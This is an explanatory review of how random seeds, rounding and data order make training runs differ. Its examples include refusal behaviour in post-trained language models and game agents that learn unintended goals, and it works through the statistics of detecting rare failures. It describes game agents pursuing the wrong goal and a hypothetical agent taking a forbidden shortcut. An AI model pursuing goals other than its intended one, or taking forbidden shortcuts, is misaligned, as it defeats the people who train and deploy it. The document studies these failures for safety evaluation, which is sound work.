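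The classifier is the weakest part of the measurement. It mistook many refusals for compliance and put the average compliance rate at 53 percent, while a correction based on human labels put it at 28 percent. Such errors could make models from the same pretraining run look too similar, because these models write nearly the same answers and the classifier would make the same mistakes on them. The researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the correction for noise, the gap in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the classifier's. The interval for the human-label gap is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excludes zero.

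### Training again from the same seed

A DataDecide pretraining seed fixes both the initialization and the data order, but reusing a seed did not reproduce the same model behavior. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, code and data, and checked that the starting weights matched exactly. After post-training, the refusal profiles of these three versions correlated at only 0.844 on average. On the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. On harmless prompts, the same-seed models agreed less than the different-seed models, with correlations of 0.819 and 0.851.

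In short test runs from one seed, nearly all the blocks of weights already differed after the first step, by a few parts in a million overall. After 100 steps, the distance between two runs was about 2 percent of the size of the weights. This distance was about the same on one machine as on two, which suggests that the cause was rounding inside the GPUs rather than a difference between machines. One possible cause is a calculation in the network's attention layers that adds numbers in a varying order, but the researchers did not isolate it. By the end of a full run, the first repeat was 94 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed.

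Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how such small differences grow in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies and added a small amount of noise to the weights of one. They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with deterministic computation, so any later difference had to come from the added noise. After training, they compared the two networks' weights and internal representations. They also checked whether the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights, which would mean the networks had settled in separate low-loss regions.

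Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Wider or shallower networks were more stable, as were networks trained with a longer warm-up (an initial period in which the step size gradually increases), but these measures did not remove the early instability. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. However, stability varied a good deal between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable.

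Kwok and colleagues compared weights, losses and representations, so the behavioural evidence comes from Chang and colleagues' reruns. Their post-training runs fit the same account. They post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the GPUs. The two versions of each model had a corrected correlation of 0.9999, which is as close as the test could measure. The resulting rounding differences therefore had no visible effect on the result of post-training, whereas rounding differences in pretraining had a large effect.

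The seed alone is therefore not enough to reproduce a pretraining run. To study a particular model again, a developer has to keep its weights or force the hardware to compute deterministically, as Kwok and colleagues did.

### Initialization and data order taken separately

Chang and colleagues also pretrained two models that each combined the initialization of one released run with the data order of another. Pairs of models that shared only the initialization correlated at 0.822, pairs that shared only the data order at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither at 0.823. With so few pretraining runs, a small effect of either could have gone unnoticed, but a large one was already unlikely because sharing both had raised the correlation between same-seed runs so little.

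This does not mean that initialization and data order have no effect. Changing either one is enough to send a run somewhere else, and so is a rounding error. If they all set off the same divergence, their effects should not add up, and there is some evidence that they don't. *Pre-training under infinite compute* compared five language models that differed only in initialization, five that differed only in data order and five that differed in both. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. Two independent, additive sources would have given

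$$\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$$

when both varied. A standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate, so these figures alone would not settle the matter, but they agree with the reruns.

Other experiments that vary one source at a time also find substantial variation from each. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* crossed five initializations with three data orders and found that both affected out-of-distribution behaviour but not in-distribution accuracy. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied substantially when only the initialization changed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined how much different kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage. It found that the broad patterns were stable, with perhaps slightly more variation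 from data order than from initialization. Unless the hardware is deterministic, rounding also contributes to the variation in experiments that change only the initialization.

A crossed design can show whether particular initializations or data orders are good in themselves. It trains a model on every combination, and the result for initialization $i$ and data order $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

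The interaction $(ab)_{ij}$ is the part that depends on the particular combination, and $e_{ij}$ is the part that would change if the same combination were trained again. Yang and Park took the initializations and data orders from ten of their pretraining seeds and trained all 90 new combinations. A seed's original score was almost uncorrelated with how well its initialization did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initializations (0.02). The best new combination scored 36 percent, though neither of the two seeds it came from had originally scored above 30 percent.

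Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction, meaning that a good run depends on pairing the right initialization with the right data order. But with only one model per combination, the grid cannot separate the interaction term $(ab)_{ij}$ from the error term $e_{ij}$. If rounding errors affected these models as they did Chang and colleagues', training the same combination twice might also give very different scores, and there would be no right combination to find. Training a few of the combinations again would show which explanation is correct. Under either explanation, a developer should not expect to find an initialization that reliably produces good runs.

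The effect of data order is easier to isolate in fine-tuning, where the starting weights are fixed and training is more stable. The effect of order can be written out for two updates. Let $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ be the slopes of the loss on two batches, $H_A$ and $H_B$ the matrices of second derivatives (the curvature), and $\eta$ the step size. Training on $A$ and then $B$ gives approximately

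$$\theta - \eta(\nabla L_A + \nabla L_B) + \eta^2 H_B \nabla L_A,$$

where $\theta$ is the starting weights. Reversing the order replaces the last term with $\eta^2 H_A \nabla L_B$, which is identical in the two-weight model but usually different in a deep network.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. All runs of a given model began from identical pretrained weights, and the seed affected only how the training pictures were batched. They trained one model on abstract squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs. Four of the five runs were nearly perfect on all three, and the fifth did much worse on all three. The runs of a different network, trained on handwritten characters, split three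 to two. Both sets of results are bimodal, with two clusters and a gap between them, as we would expect if some runs learn the general relation and others learn something narrower.

Five runs are too few to estimate how often a run fails, and only two of the many combinations of network and training set showed such a clear split on every test. But those two generalized best, so the failures affected the models a developer would have chosen.

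Deliberate ordering can have much larger effects. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network that saw its examples in the same order on every pass reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new problems, even when that order was random, while one whose examples were reshuffled for each pass reached 0.30 percent. This shows how much information an order can carry, but it is little evidence about ordinary variation between seeds, which is the difference between one fresh shuffle and another.

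### What each rerun costs

Chang and colleagues recorded the compute used by every training run. A pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, or four days on a machine with eight GPUs, and a post-training run took about 30 GPU-hours with their more efficient settings. For each kind of rerun, the table shows the compute needed for one model on the main recipe and the correlation between the refusal profiles of the old and new models.

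| What the developer repeats | What changes | GPU-hours | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, same seed | Rounding | 30 | 1.00 |
| Post-training, new seed | Order of the post-training data | 30 | 0.985 |
| Pretraining and post-training, same pretraining seed | Mainly rounding in pretraining | 775 | 0.844 |
| Pretraining and post-training, new pretraining seed | Initialization and data order | 775 | 0.814 |

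A developer who repeated only post-training would therefore get the impression that the pipeline almost fully determines which prompts a model refuses, when the agreement between runs comes from their shared pretrained model. Repeating only post-training does show whether a particular pretrained model would lead to the same refusals if its post-training were rerun. That may be all a company needs to know if it has already pretrained its model and will not do so again. If it pretrains a replacement on the same data, it should test the new model's refusals again.

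For the overall refusal rate, post-training runs are more informative but still have a ceiling. With $J$ pretraining runs and $K$ post-training runs of each, the variance of a recipe's estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{JK}.$$

Increasing $K$ reduces only the second term. In Chang and colleagues' data, a single model's average typically lay 3.4 percentage points from the average for its recipe. Using three pretraining runs with one post-training run each reduced this error to 2.0 points. Their variance shares imply that three post-training runs of a single pretrained model would reduce it only to about 3.0 points, and that more runs could not bring it below about 2.7. Errors of this size matter because the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two recipes using one model each ranked them in the wrong order 23 percent of the time.

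The best division of a fixed budget follows from the same formula. If a pretraining run costs $c_b$ and a post-training run costs $c_c$, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_b}{c_c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

With a cost ratio of 25 and shares of 19 and 32 percent, $K$ is about four. For refusal profiles, where post-training contributes much less, the same calculation gives one or two. After a pretraining run, a few extra post-training runs are worthwhile for measuring averages, but they don't replace a second pretraining run.

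Using published collections of models greatly reduces the compute such studies need. Pretraining all 75 DataDecide models would have taken roughly 56,000 GPU-hours at Chang and colleagues' rate, while post-training and testing the main set of models took about 5,000. Shorter pretraining runs may also help. Yang and Park fine-tuned earlier saved versions of 266 of their models, all taken at the same pretraining loss, and the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the finished models. Some of these versions were saved about a third of the way through training. Nobody has shown that this shortcut works for refusals in a language model.

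Whether the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed matters more also depends on the behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that a new pretraining seed added more disagreement about refusals than a new fine-tuning seed did, but they cite earlier work on BERT that found the reverse on ordinary language tasks. Pretraining seeds also matter for reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training.

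The refusal results come from one family of models with at most a billion weights, far smaller than deployed models, and the same-seed reruns cover only one of them. Post-training stopped before any reinforcement learning, whose random sampling could make post-training seeds matter more. Larger models may also agree more closely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training. Testing this directly would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs of models with seven billion weights, and each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU.

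## How many runs to train and how to read their spread

When one pretraining run takes hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours, a developer will want to do as few as possible. The number needed depends on what the developer wants to find out. Five or ten runs can give a useful estimate of a pipeline's average refusal rate, but finding a goal that one model in a hundred learns takes about 300 runs. In either case, some of the spread in the results is test noise, which the developer has to allow for before concluding that the models differ.

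### Noise from the test

Suppose ten models each have a true refusal rate of exactly 10 percent on harmless requests, and a tester gives each model its own set of 100 prompts. The measured rates will typically spread over about 9 percentage points, perhaps from 6 to 15 percent, even though the models are equally cautious.

The law of total variance separates this noise from real differences. Let $\theta_r$ be the true rate for run $r$ and $s_r$ the measured rate. Then

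$$\mathrm{Var}(s_r) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_r) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s_r \mid r)\right].$$

The first term on the right is the between-run variance and the second is sampling noise. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is $0.1 \times 0.9 / 100 = 0.0009$, or a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the measured variance leaves an estimate of the between-run variance.

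*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise further, into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same division. Adding questions reduces both kinds of noise, while collecting more answers per question reduces only prediction noise.

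Giving every model the same questions also helps, because a hard question tends to be hard for all of them. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when only their overall scores are compared. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

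The usual formulas for prediction noise assume that chance affects each question separately. Wang points out that this holds for repeated answers from one model but not for training seeds, since a different seed can change the answers to many questions together. Whether it does depends on the benchmark. Among models that differed only in training seed, Wang found more statistically significant differences than chance would produce on NQ and fewer on HellaSwag.

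### Jordan's case that most variation is harmless

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that ordinary differences in accuracy between runs are nearly all noise, even when every run is evaluated on the same test set. The noise comes from borderline examples, which some runs get right and others get wrong by chance. A run that gets more of them right on one test set may not do so on another.

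The argument rests on an estimate of how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of test examples. Let $e_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if not, and let $\mathrm{err}_S$ be the run's error rate on a test set of $n$ examples. With all variances taken across runs, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(e_i)\right).$$

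The subtracted sum is the variance we would see if each run's errors on different examples were independent. The remainder measures how much those errors rise and fall together, which is the covariance term in Zhou and colleagues' formula for unstable test sets. A run that really is better than another tends to do better on many examples.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the best runs exceeded 95 percent, but choosing a seed by its test score would have gained almost nothing. When Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

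The estimator gives the same answer. In the 2023 version of Jordan's paper, independent errors alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves about 0.03 points. The table compares measured and estimated standard deviations, in percentage points, for several kinds of training.

| | Measured on the test set | Estimated without test-set noise |
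|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Jordan also shows that the noise is unavoidable if a pipeline's runs are collectively calibrated, as earlier research found they roughly are. Calibration here means that if 30 percent of runs label certain pictures "cat", then about 30 percent of those pictures really are cats. Take a two-class problem and an image that a share $q$ of runs call a cat, so that it is a cat with probability $q$. A randomly chosen run is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the variance between runs on that image is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. Averaging over $n$ images gives a noise variance of

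$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

With an error rate of 10 percent and 1,000 test images, test accuracy will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across equally good runs. The formula behind this estimate closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

The conclusion applies to average accuracy, not to individual answers. In a related experiment, two CIFAR-10 models trained with different seeds gave different labels to about 5 percent of the test images. Similar disagreement between two medical models might matter a great deal to a patient whose scan they labeled differently, even if both models made the same number of mistakes overall.

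### What remains out of distribution

Jordan found two exceptions, both of which matter for learned goals. One is unstable training. BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, kept nearly all of its measured variation after the correction, as did the CIFAR-10 classifier when its training stopped early.

The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on three collections that differ from the training photographs, including ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The estimated standard deviations were 0.18 to 0.26 points, compared with 0.034 on the ordinary test, and the variance on ImageNet-Sketch was 58 times that on the ordinary test. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs meant to match the original, the standard deviation was only 0.071.

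D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers varied only about twice as much on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test, but noise inflated the ordinary figure. After removing this noise, Jordan found a standard deviation on ObjectNet about five times the ordinary one, though for a smaller network. A run that was good on one shifted test was hardly ever better on another. The strongest relation was between two collections that both contain drawings, and even there one score explained only 14 percent of the variance in the other.

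Jordan leaves the cause of this extra variance open. Underspecification is a natural explanation, since training limits errors on familiar inputs much more tightly than on unfamiliar ones. The correction cannot account for the largest differences on stress tests, since it would lower the standard deviation of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models on the preposition sentences only from 18 points to 17.9.

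Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in *The MultiBERTs* after pretraining BERT 25 times. They used each copy in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied (62.6 percent, give or take 1.2 points), but the correlation between a system's gender bias about occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending largely on the pretraining seed.

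Their test covered only 60 occupations, so they needed a method that accounts for both a small number of runs and a small test. Their procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the runs and the test examples with replacement and recalculates the result each time. They used it to compare two ways of reducing the bias with text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. One method added this text after pretraining, and the other used it throughout pretraining. The second seemed better by 0.064 on the correlation, but the advantage disappeared or reversed in 13 percent of the resamples. This happened in only 0.5 percent when they resampled the runs alone, so ignoring the small test set would have made an inconclusive result look reliable.

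### Variation within one model

A model's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, and it is easy to confuse this with variation between runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided error into

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

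and defined error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. A model that makes the same mistake every time has an error-incoherence of 0, and it approaches 1 as the mistakes become unpredictable.

This decomposition normally describes what happens when researchers train a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but no more consistent on the hardest ones, and sometimes less.

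An example shows how far the two kinds of variation can come apart. Suppose an agent can finish a task properly or take a forbidden shortcut. In pipeline A, half the runs always take the shortcut and the other half never do. In pipeline B, every run takes it half the time. If $\theta_r$ is the rate for run $r$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average over runs, the variance of a single attempt by a randomly chosen run is

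$$\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_r) + \mathbb{E}\left[\theta_r(1-\theta_r)\right].$$

| | Average rate | Variance between runs | Variance within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pipeline B | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

A tester would need several answers from each run to tell these pipelines apart, because one answer from each would not be enough even with many runs. The models in pipeline A that take the shortcut have an error-incoherence of 0, so Hägele and colleagues would count their failure as bias. Under the traditional decomposition, which averages over training runs, much of the same failure would count as variance, because retraining might remove it.

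Hägele and colleagues' results therefore concern how consistently a given model errs, and they leave open whether another run would err in the same way. The researchers suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than pursuit of a wrong goal. Even if that is right on average, a few runs could still produce models that consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their method also needs a known correct answer to measure bias, which they acknowledge limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

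### When the runs form clusters

Pipeline A's average describes none of its models, and real training can produce similar results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers on addition and counting, then tested them on longer problems than they had seen. The addition runs used 200 seeds at each model size, with training on numbers of up to 35 digits and testing on 40 digits. The counting runs used 250 seeds, with training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and testing on 60. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer problems well and one that mostly failed.

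A strict scoring rule might create such clusters artificially. In these tests, one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong, so a small difference in skill could produce a large difference in score. The researchers also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The addition runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had split. The clusters were less distinct for counting, where the failed runs spread out more.

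They also found clusters in a pretrained language model. Pretraining a model hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, and randomized the weights in its last attention layer and output layer. They then continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero on the exam. At 10 percent, some runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher.

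The clusters at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, and the researchers checked them with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked distribution. Random samples from a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. The loss on the training text, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so an ordinary training curve would not have revealed the split.

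These runs shared most of their pretrained weights, so they are only a substitute for independent pretraining. They also differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This shows that some runs can learn a capability that others don't, but on its own it is little evidence about goals. The experiments on English questions, where the seeds split between two rules, are a closer analogy to models learning different goals.

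A mean and standard deviation describe clustered results poorly. If a share $p$ of runs score $a$ and the rest score $b$, the standard deviation is

$$|a-b|\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

If 90 percent of runs score 100 and the rest score 0, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 30. Reporting this as 90 plus or minus 30 gives a range that reaches an impossible 120, centred on a score no run achieved. Reporting the share of runs in each cluster and the average within it is more informative. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some range as the networks became wider, which hid the fact that fewer runs were succeeding while the successful ones kept improving.

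Small sweeps often miss clusters. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73 percent of the time. When a failure does appear, its rate remains very uncertain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports one poor result in three runs and describes the failure as occurring in roughly one run in three, but that result is compatible with any true rate from about 1 to 91 percent. Other behaviours hardly varied across the same runs. All three runs reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length, so a developer has to measure the spread separately for each behaviour. The dip test has little power with so few runs, and plotting every run is a better guide.

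### Enough runs to compare averages

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change to a pipeline lowers the average rate of some behaviour. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The other two numbers set the acceptable risks of error. With $z_\alpha = 1.96$, the developer will wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time when there is none, and with $z_\beta = 0.84$ will detect a real difference of size $\Delta$ 80 percent of the time.

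Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates how many runs are needed to compare two versions when the standard deviation across seeds is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each version, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. With a single run of each version, the results would have to differ by 2.77 standard deviations, or about 14 points, to stand out from variation between seeds.

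The standard deviation must come from separate training runs. Testing one model on more prompts, or several saved versions from the same run, doesn't measure how much runs differ. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), for example, treats the training run as the unit of replication and saved versions as repeated measurements of it. For the same reason, twenty post-training runs of one pretrained model count as only one observation of pretraining.

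A developer rarely knows $\sigma$ in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds, but even that gives only a rough estimate. Ginjala and colleagues estimated the spread from six runs and warned that the resulting sample sizes were accurate only to an order of magnitude. By standard theory, if results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times an estimate from six runs. Because the sample-size formula squares the standard deviation, the true requirement could be anywhere from 6 to about 95 runs when the calculated one is 16.

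Paired comparisons can reduce the number of runs needed. If a developer can apply the change to existing pretrained models, comparing each model before and after the change cancels much of the variation between models. Sellam and colleagues did this with their 25 copies of BERT, continuing to train each on the text with swapped pronouns. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a clear result even though the ranges before and after overlapped.

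Reducing the variation between seeds can also reduce the number of runs needed. In one of Verma's experiments, models with weights stored in a 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as models in a more precise format, which cut the runs needed from 56 to about 7. This helps when comparing recipes, but not when studying how much the original pipeline varies, because it changes the variation being measured.

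When results are clustered, comparing the share of runs in each cluster makes more sense than comparing averages, but it usually takes many runs. If 30 percent of runs learn the wrong rule under one recipe and 10 percent under another, a developer needs about 60 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five runs of each, the developer would expect one or two failures under the first recipe and one or none under the second, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

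### Enough runs to find a rare behaviour

Safety researchers may care less about the average than about whether any run learns something dangerous. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all lack it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour appears in 10 percent of runs, 29 runs are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. In an experiment with 512 identically trained agents, one learned a different goal from the rest. If the true rate is one in 512, the same chance of seeing the behaviour would require about 1,530 runs. But a single case is too little to establish the rate, which could plausibly be as high as 1.1 percent or as low as one in 20,000.

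When no run shows the behaviour, the same formula gives an upper limit on its rate. After 20 such runs, the highest rate $p$ that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time satisfies $(1-p)^{20} = 0.05$, which gives about 14 percent. The table shows how this limit falls with more runs. Its second column gives the margin of error on an average, as a multiple of the standard deviation between runs.

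| Runs | Margin of error on the average | Chance of missing a behaviour found in 10% of runs | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 12% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.2 | under 0.01% | 3% |

The second column helps to explain why ten seeds is a common choice in reinforcement learning. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used ten in *CRAX*, a set of tests for agents that must obey safety limits, because they found that margins of error shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Ten is sensible for ranking algorithms by average performance, but about a third of the time, ten seeds would miss a failure that affects one run in ten.

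These calculations assume that the test always detects the behaviour. If it detects only half the models that have it, a behaviour present in 10 percent of runs appears in only 5 percent of results, and the number of runs needed rises from 29 to 59. False alarms become a problem in large sweeps. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal models will flag about five out of 512, so the tester should check each flagged model again on new prompts.

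### From the pipeline to the deployed model

A seed sweep supports a claim about the pipeline, such as "fewer than 14 percent of runs learn this goal", but a company usually deploys one model, and people want to know about that model. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most research on BERT had used the single version that Google released. On most tasks, its scores fell within the range of the 25 copies that Sellam and colleagues trained, but it scored above all of them on one task and below all of them on another. Small differences in how the copies were trained may be part of the reason. Either way, conclusions from the released model would not always have applied to BERT models in general.

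The error bars usually published for a released model reflect only the choice of test questions and the randomness of the model's answers. They describe that model adequately, but Ginjala and colleagues point out that they omit the larger uncertainty from training, which matters for any claim about the method.

For the deployed model, a sweep supplies a starting estimate that direct tests can then revise. Suppose 20 other runs are clean, and the developer cautiously assumes a 14 percent chance that the deployed model has the wrong goal. The developer then gives it a stress test that every model with the right goal passes and that one in five models with the wrong goal passes by luck. If it passes, the chance that it has the wrong goal falls to

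$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.2}{0.14 \times 0.2 + 0.86 \times 1} \approx 3\%.$$

The test on the deployed model provides most of the evidence here, and the sweep makes its result easier to interpret. If half of all runs had the wrong goal, a model that passed the same test would still have a 17 percent chance of having the wrong goal. A sweep can also show whether the stress test works, by providing models that fail it.

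The starting estimate applies only if the deployed model is like a random run from the same pipeline. Developers often train several models and release the one with the best scores. If the wrong goal affects those scores, this selection could make it more or less likely in the released model. Developers may also run the sweep on a smaller model or leave out the last stages of post-training to save money. The sweep then measures the failure rate of a different pipeline, and the developer needs separate evidence that this rate applies to the deployed model.

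## Agents that learn different goals from different seeds

The clearest evidence that a seed can change what a model pursues without making it less competent comes from small agents that play video games. Researchers can train hundreds of them on a modest budget and can infer an agent's aim fairly easily from the object it walks up to. In the largest of these studies, agents from one pipeline crossed a maze equally quickly but headed for different objects. Whether they had different goals is less certain, because some may have been unable to detect one of the objects.

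### Coins, cheese and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning on games with randomly generated levels, so that memorizing a route would not help. In CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a relocated coin, the coin had always been beside a wall at the right-hand end during training. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's actions and reward estimates therefore fitted two different goals, and neither was the intended one.

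The researchers also used two mazes. In the first, the reward was a piece of cheese, always placed in the upper right corner during training. The agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

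These results were consistent across several seeds, but a goal that only a small fraction of runs learn would probably not appear in so few. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, so a much larger sweep would have required a lot of compute.

### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the yellow-line result and found that the line was often missing from the images the agent received in the original maze. The game draws each image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. Shrinking erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. An agent cannot choose a red line that is missing from its image, so the 89 percent figure is weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it appears.

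They therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, in which both objects were visible and had pure colours. It had no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. The episode ended when the agent reached either object. Training an agent took about 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

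In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, with only the seed differing between runs. The researchers then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing a yellow gem and a line of another colour. They measured preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first, and capability as the average length of an episode. A trained agent typically took 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. The second measure was needed because an agent moving at random would reach each object first about half the time, as would a competent agent with no preference.

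In such a small maze, an agent on its way to one object often walks over the other. To measure how often, the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 percent of the time. They therefore counted a score of 80 percent as full preference. If an agent aims for object A in a share $q$ of mazes and for object B in the rest, its expected score for A is

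$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

A score of 50 percent means the agent aims for each object equally often, and 20 percent means it always aims for B. A score well above 80 percent suggests that the agent is avoiding B. In a later experiment, some agents trained on red lines scored this high when the other object was a blue or green line, and the researchers suspect these agents mistook the blue and green lines for walls.

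### Red lines, green lines and colour channels

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents remained capable and strongly preferred the gem. Several were equally capable but had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the 100 now went to the line and others to the gem, and most remained capable.

Anyone who ran only the red-line test would have concluded that the seed made little difference. Langosco and colleagues may therefore have found consistent results partly because they used a red line and only a few seeds.

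Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the split to how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, giving the intensity of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward. The maze's background textures were unevenly spread across the channels, so the researchers replaced them with plain black and trained 100 new agents. The red-line and green-line results then looked much more alike.

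An object on a black background is invisible in any colour channel where its value is zero. The table shows what an agent relying on only one channel would see.

| Objects in the maze | Agent using only red | Agent using only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

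Where both objects are visible, the line looks exactly as the yellow line did in that channel during training, so we expect the agent to choose it.

The last row can be used to measure which channel an agent uses. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since a red line is invisible in the green channel. They generally did, and one preference accounted for 56 percent of the variance in the other ($R^2 = 0.56$).

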